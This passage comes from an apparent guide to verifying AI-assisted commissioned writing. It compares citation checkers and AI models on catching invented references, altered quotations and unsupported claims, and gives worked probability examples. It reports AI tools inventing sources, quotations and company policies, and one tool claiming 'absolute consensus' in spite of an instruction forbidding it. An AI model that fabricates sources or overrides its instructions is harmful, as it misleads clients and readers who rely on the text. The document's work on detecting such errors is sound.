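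*The Sydney Morning Herald* was stricter in a case that would arguably have passed Gigot's test. In June 2026 it removed an article by Cath Ellis, a professor who studies academic integrity, after she admitted using AI. Her university said she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material and that the article reflected ideas she had developed over more than a decade. The newspaper's executive editor replied that AI "cannot be used to write stories for publication".

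A strict ban also covers uses that few readers would mind. The contributor whose articles Crikey removed said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and improve some phrases, but not to write the articles. If a client bans AI outright, honest writers may give up spellcheckers with AI features while others keep using AI without disclosing it.

Copyright law applies a different test from Gigot's. It protects an author's wording but not the underlying ideas, so a columnist can hold a genuine opinion and still own little of the text that expresses it. The *Journal* could reasonably decide that the column was Druckenmiller's, but if another newspaper reprinted it without permission, he might have to show which sentences he had written.

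## Checks that catch each kind of error

Clients seldom recover much of a loss from the people who caused it, so checking the work before using it is usually cheaper. Some checks take seconds, but a draft can pass those and still be badly wrong. Other checks need someone who knows the subject.

Consider an invented commission. A company that makes electric bicycles pays an agency for a report on the German market. The report has 40 references, and four of them are false:

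- Reference 7 cites a trade association's survey that does not exist.
- Reference 15 cites a real journal article but gives the wrong authors and year.
- Reference 23 cites a real interview with a bicycle dealer, but the sentence that the report quotes is not in it.
- Reference 31 cites real government figures for sales of all bicycles, which the report presents as sales of electric ones.

### Does the source exist?

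This check needs only the reference list. Someone searches for each title and opens each link, which takes a minute or two per reference. It would catch reference 7 but miss the other three, whose sources are real.

Software can do the same search in bulk. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of their references in the first search of two scholarly databases. The match rate would be lower for the bicycle report, which mostly cites press releases, news articles and official statistics that such databases often lack. If software can't find a reference from a business document, that should be treated only as a reason for a person to check it.

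Few people seem to run even this check. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there after a journal had published the paper.

People's names need checking too. Tobitt reports that in September 2026, a service that connects journalists with experts removed the profile of a supposed art therapist. News outlets including Forbes and Vice had quoted her more than 30 times. There was no sign of her practice online, so a quick search could have raised doubts before the first quotation.

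### Do the title, author and date match?

Comparing each reference with the publisher's own record catches garbled citations, like reference 15, and invented ones that combine parts of real works. Looking up the DOI, the permanent identifier that many journal articles carry, helps only a little. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested verification tools on computer science references, and a program that only looked up DOIs caught 22% of the false ones. Fewer than half of the correct references had a DOI.

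Several programs check both whether a cited work exists and whether the citation's details are correct. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of them on 104 references they had verified by hand.

| Checker | False references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
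| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test was small, and 26 of the 33 false references came from a single document. Some of the false references were real works cited with wrong details. Even so, every checker flagged more than a quarter of the correct references.

If RefChecker did as well on the bicycle report, it would probably flag references 7 and 15, along with about 19 of the 38 whose details are correct. The company would have 21 references to open instead of 40. But references 23 and 31 are among those 38, and RefChecker would be no more likely to flag them than the others. The chance that it would pass at least one of them is about three in four.

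As with AI detectors, a flag is worth less when most of the material is sound. Let r be the share of references that are false, d the share of those that a tool catches, and f the share of sound references that it wrongly flags. The share of its flags that are right is

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

In a test by Kim and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the false references and flagged 5% of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% but flagged 16% of the sound ones. If 2% of references in conference papers are false, a share the researchers consider realistic, about one in six of Gemini's flags would be right, and about one in ten of Claude's. The 13 tools in the main comparison flagged between 4% and 70% of the sound references.

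*GhostCite* (2026) reports a much better result. Its researchers checked by hand 400 references that their software had flagged, and 392 of them were invalid. But the software had screened only references generated by language models, and about half of those were false. On a list where 2% of references are false, about half of the flags from a tool with the same error rates would be wrong.

When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the sound ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only when several databases lack it, and otherwise asking a person to look. Most of the models they tested had particular trouble with titles a word or two off and with author lists swapped between papers.

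Newer chatbots do better. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, altered one detail at a time in real references. GPT-5.5 caught 90% of the altered references in a PDF and 97% when they were supplied as structured data, and it labeled 5% to 6% of the sound ones hallucinated. A client can get the same benefit by asking the writer for the reference list as a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 was much worse at identifying uncertain cases. Public records could not settle 245 of the PDF references, such as one that listed an author as Mike instead of Michael, and GPT-5.5 labeled 152 of them hallucinated.

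### What makers' accuracy figures leave out

Li and colleagues also built their own checker, which they report is 97% accurate on references they had altered themselves. They ran it on 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated, and it caught 97.1% and called none of them sound. But all 957 were false, so that test can't measure how many sound references the checker would flag. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a similar test of another checker on 100 known false references, where a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

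When Li and colleagues tested GPTZero's checker, it caught 757 of 1,122 altered references (67%), well below the company's estimated catch rate of 99%. It also flagged 372 of 1,001 sound references (37%). Many of the alterations were small, such as a wrong page range, and so were harder to spot than a wholly invented source. The researchers were also presenting a rival tool. Buyers should ask the maker of any checker how many sound references it flagged in testing, and in what kind of document.

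### Does the quotation appear word for word?

The reviewer opens the source itself and searches it for the quoted words. The search takes seconds, and for reference 23 it finds nothing. If the sources are saved as files, a simple script can check every quotation in a report.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the same 102 research articles that mention a European weather pattern called the Spanish plume. They asked each tool for a supporting quotation from each article, with its page number, then used a script to search the article for the quoted words. All 201 quotations from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were exact. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations, and fewer than half of its exact quotations were on the page it gave.

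The reviewer should search the cited document, not the whole web. In one case, NotebookLM took a sentence from a referee's comment on a manuscript and attributed it to the published article. A web search would have found the sentence and seemed to confirm the attribution.

Language models are less reliable than a text search for checking that a quotation matches its source word for word. Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words with synonyms in quotations from court opinions, and the six AI agents they tested caught between 31% and 95% of the changes. But a text search can't show whether a quotation is fair, because an exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out the sentence that follows.

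### Does the source support the claim?

Somebody has to read the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence in the report. For reference 31, this means noticing that the government's table covers all bicycles. This is slow, but no quicker check would catch the error.

Liu and colleagues tested how well software can catch errors in legal writing. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common, and put errors into half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what courts had decided. They used five types of error found in real filings. In one filing, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a reference number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Another lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation complaints that the decision doesn't discuss.

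The researchers gave AI agents access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The first five rows show the share of each error type that three of the agents caught.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
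| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misstated decision | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Share of all flags that were right | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but most of its flags were wrong. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. More than half of the excerpts contained an error. Errors are rarer in an ordinary brief, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong there.

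Some failures come from missing documents rather than poor reading. For many cases, only commercial databases have the official page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, while GPT-5 looked elsewhere and flagged 25%. GPT-5's more thorough checking took about 15 steps per excerpt, even though the typical excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. The agents also found over ten mistakes that lawyers had left in the original briefs, such as a misspelled case name.

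Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of each opinion, so access was not a problem. The test used 3,396 short claims, written with a model's help, about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The opinion supported some claims, contradicted others, and did not contain the rest. The models labelled between 81% and 97% of the claims correctly, and on average they rejected only 2.2% of the supported claims. They accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of those that it did not contain. The last figure was 49% for the weakest model and under 4% for the best, Gemini 3 Flash, but the researchers had used Gemini 3 Flash to help build the test, so its score may overstate its accuracy.

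Missing support is harder for models to detect than contradiction. The hardest claims referred to an earlier case that the opinion never mentioned, and the models judged only 72% of these correctly on average. They also accepted claims based on legal information that was not in the opinion. One claim said an appeal was about leaving the scene of an accident, which fairly described the law involved, but the opinion gave only the section number. Many of the failures in KPMG's report were of the same general kind.

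Only 8 of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, so repeating the check with a different model should catch some of the errors the first one misses. The low rate of false alarms also suggests that software is much more useful when it has the right document than when it has to find it.

### Does the text overlap with its inputs or the web?

Comparing a draft with the material given to the tool is easy because the writer has both, and it would have exposed the copying in Nota's stories. Checking against the web usually means paying for a plagiarism checker, which can miss a near-copy. There is little public evidence on how many AI rewrites these checkers catch, and having one did not prevent copying at CNET.

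For a review or a feature, an editor can search for earlier pieces on the same subject and read the closest one or two. AI detectors don't help because they measure only style.

### Does it fit the brief, and can the client prove its claims?

Reading the whole finished text catches leftover chatbot remarks. Tobitt describes an article on the site Space Daily that began, "Now I have all the verified sources I need." A program could search drafts for such remarks, but their wording varies, and a person notices them immediately.

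Comparing the text with the brief takes longer and works only if the brief states the audience, country and date. The bicycle company would check that each figure is for Germany and the year it asked about. Software does this check poorly, as the lenient automated judge in the Remote Labor Index showed.

The client needs to hold evidence for product claims, such as a test result or a sales record. Someone has to list each factual claim in the copy and write the evidence beside it. Finding the same number on several websites isn't enough, as Google's gouda advertisement showed.

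### Why every reference must be opened

A busy manager at the bicycle company may open 10 of the 40 references at random. Suppose that opening a false reference always exposes it. Let N be the number of references, k the number that are false and n the number opened. The chance of finding at least one false reference is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 40, k = 4 and n = 10, this works out as

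1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 70%

With a single false reference, the chance is 10/40, or 25%.

| References opened | Finds at least one of four | Finds all four | Finds a single false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 30% | 75% |
| 39 | 100% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Checking a sample of references is a reasonable way to decide whether to reject a report. If one of the first ten is false, the company can send the whole report back and make the agency check the rest. But a sample can't ensure that the remaining references are correct. Ten references contain, on average, only one of the four false ones, and a manager who checks 30 will usually still miss at least one. The company also doesn't know in advance how many references are false, so it can't work out how large a sample would be enough.

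If nobody has about four hours to check all 40, the manager should open the references behind the figures the company will act on first, and ask the agency to cut claims that nobody has checked.

### Preventing errors during drafting

Source-first drafting makes these checks much easier. The writer collects and reads the sources, gives the model only those, and instructs it to mark where they don't answer the question. Al Kalbani and colleagues had their three tools write a synthesis of the 102 articles this way, without web access. None of the tools cited a nonexistent article. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which text, found the texts largely accurate but short on insight.

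The tools named no nonexistent articles with the fixed set, but they also named none in the five web searches that the researchers scored, so the study does not show that the fixed set prevented inventions. (In a sixth search, which the researchers excluded for other reasons, NotebookLM invented one.) The tools still misread articles in the fixed set. Of the 84 articles that mentioned the weather pattern only in passing, the tools classed between 40% and 79% as substantial discussions of it. In one text, a tool claimed "absolute consensus" on a point, although the instructions forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources showed it. Another text repeated a mistaken description of the pattern from several of the articles.

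A person also needs to check that the set of articles is complete. When five tools searched for the articles themselves, they found only 57 of the 102 between them. Codex found 42 on its own and 82 after the researchers logged it in to a university library. If a firm's tool can open only free pages, its report will leave out paywalled articles.

Writers should also record the passage behind each claim in a table that lists the claim, source, page and exact words. In the bicycle report, the row for reference 31 would have shown a heading about all bicycles next to a claim about electric ones. Al Kalbani and colleagues could check the quotations in such a table by script, but had to check those in the finished texts by hand, and for the longest text they checked only the first two of its ten parts. Writers should copy each passage from the source themselves, or use a script to confirm that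 it appears there, because a model can invent a passage as easily as a reference.

Writing a claim first and then looking for a source is a poor method. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which leading models had to name the paper that a passage of text was citing. The models succeeded 4% to 18% of the time, or 35% with search tools, compared with 70% for human experts. Newer models may well do better, but the method still encourages a search for any source that seems to agree.

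Keeping drafts and prompts takes little effort, but there is no good evidence that it prevents errors. It mainly helps afterwards, when a client asks how a false reference got in or accuses a writer of using a language model. Such records might have settled the doubts about Jerry Falade's novel.

There is also no direct evidence that naming one responsible person reduces errors in commissioned writing. The argument for it is that reviewers check less carefully when they expect others to check. The person needs the authority to refuse a draft and enough time to read it, which Nota's editor lacked.

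### Checking tools that publish unread

Nobody reads a chatbot's reply before the customer does, so the checks have to come before launch and afterwards. Before launch, the person responsible for each policy can write test questions with the correct answers. Some should have the answer "no", and others should have no answer in the documents, so that the chatbot should pass the customer to staff. Someone should run the questions several times, because replies vary, and again whenever the documents or the model change. The evidence that this finds errors comes from New York, where reporters exposed a chatbot's illegal advice by asking about rules they already knew. Nobody has measured how many errors such testing prevents after launch.

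Narrowing the scope means letting the tool answer only on subjects covered by current documents. New York seems to have tried this, but the reporting doesn't include error rates from before and after the change.

A second model could compare each reply with the documents before the customer sees it. Demir and Canbaz's results suggest it would catch most replies that contradict a policy page and fewer that invent a policy, as Cursor's bot did. If the page is out of date, the second model would approve the wrong answer.

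After launch, someone who knows the policies should read a random sample of the logs. In the furniture shop example, where 1% of replies were false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false reply (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Extra conversations about refunds and cancellations are also worth reading, because false promises cost the most there. Evidence that log review reduces errors is also lacking, but complaints are a poor substitute for it.

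### The cheapest check for each failure

In each of these public cases, a check that takes minutes would probably have exposed the error.

| Failure | Case | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | EY Canada's loyalty report | Search for each title |
| Garbled citation | Terry Carney's article in Deloitte's Australian report | Compare the title with the published article |
| Invented quotation | Pierre Poilievre in *The New York Times* | Search the speech for the quoted words |
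| Unsupported claim | Verbund in KPMG's report | Read the cited press release |
| Copied text from a web page | Alex Preston's review | Read it beside earlier reviews of the novel |
| Copied text from the user's input | Nota's local news sites | Compare the story with the article pasted in |
| False accusation over an invented source | Jonathan Turley and the *Washington Post* article | Look for the article in the newspaper's archive |
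| False accusation of machine authorship | The copywriter Mark | Read the dated drafts he sent |
| Leftover chatbot text | Bristol Live's Facebook post | Read to the end before posting |
| Unproven product claim | Google's gouda advertisement | Ask for the evidence behind the figure |
| Unread tool contradicts a policy | Air Canada's chatbot | Ask it about refunds after travel and compare the answer with the policy page |
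| Unread tool invents a policy | Cursor's support bot | Ask it about a fault that no help page explains |
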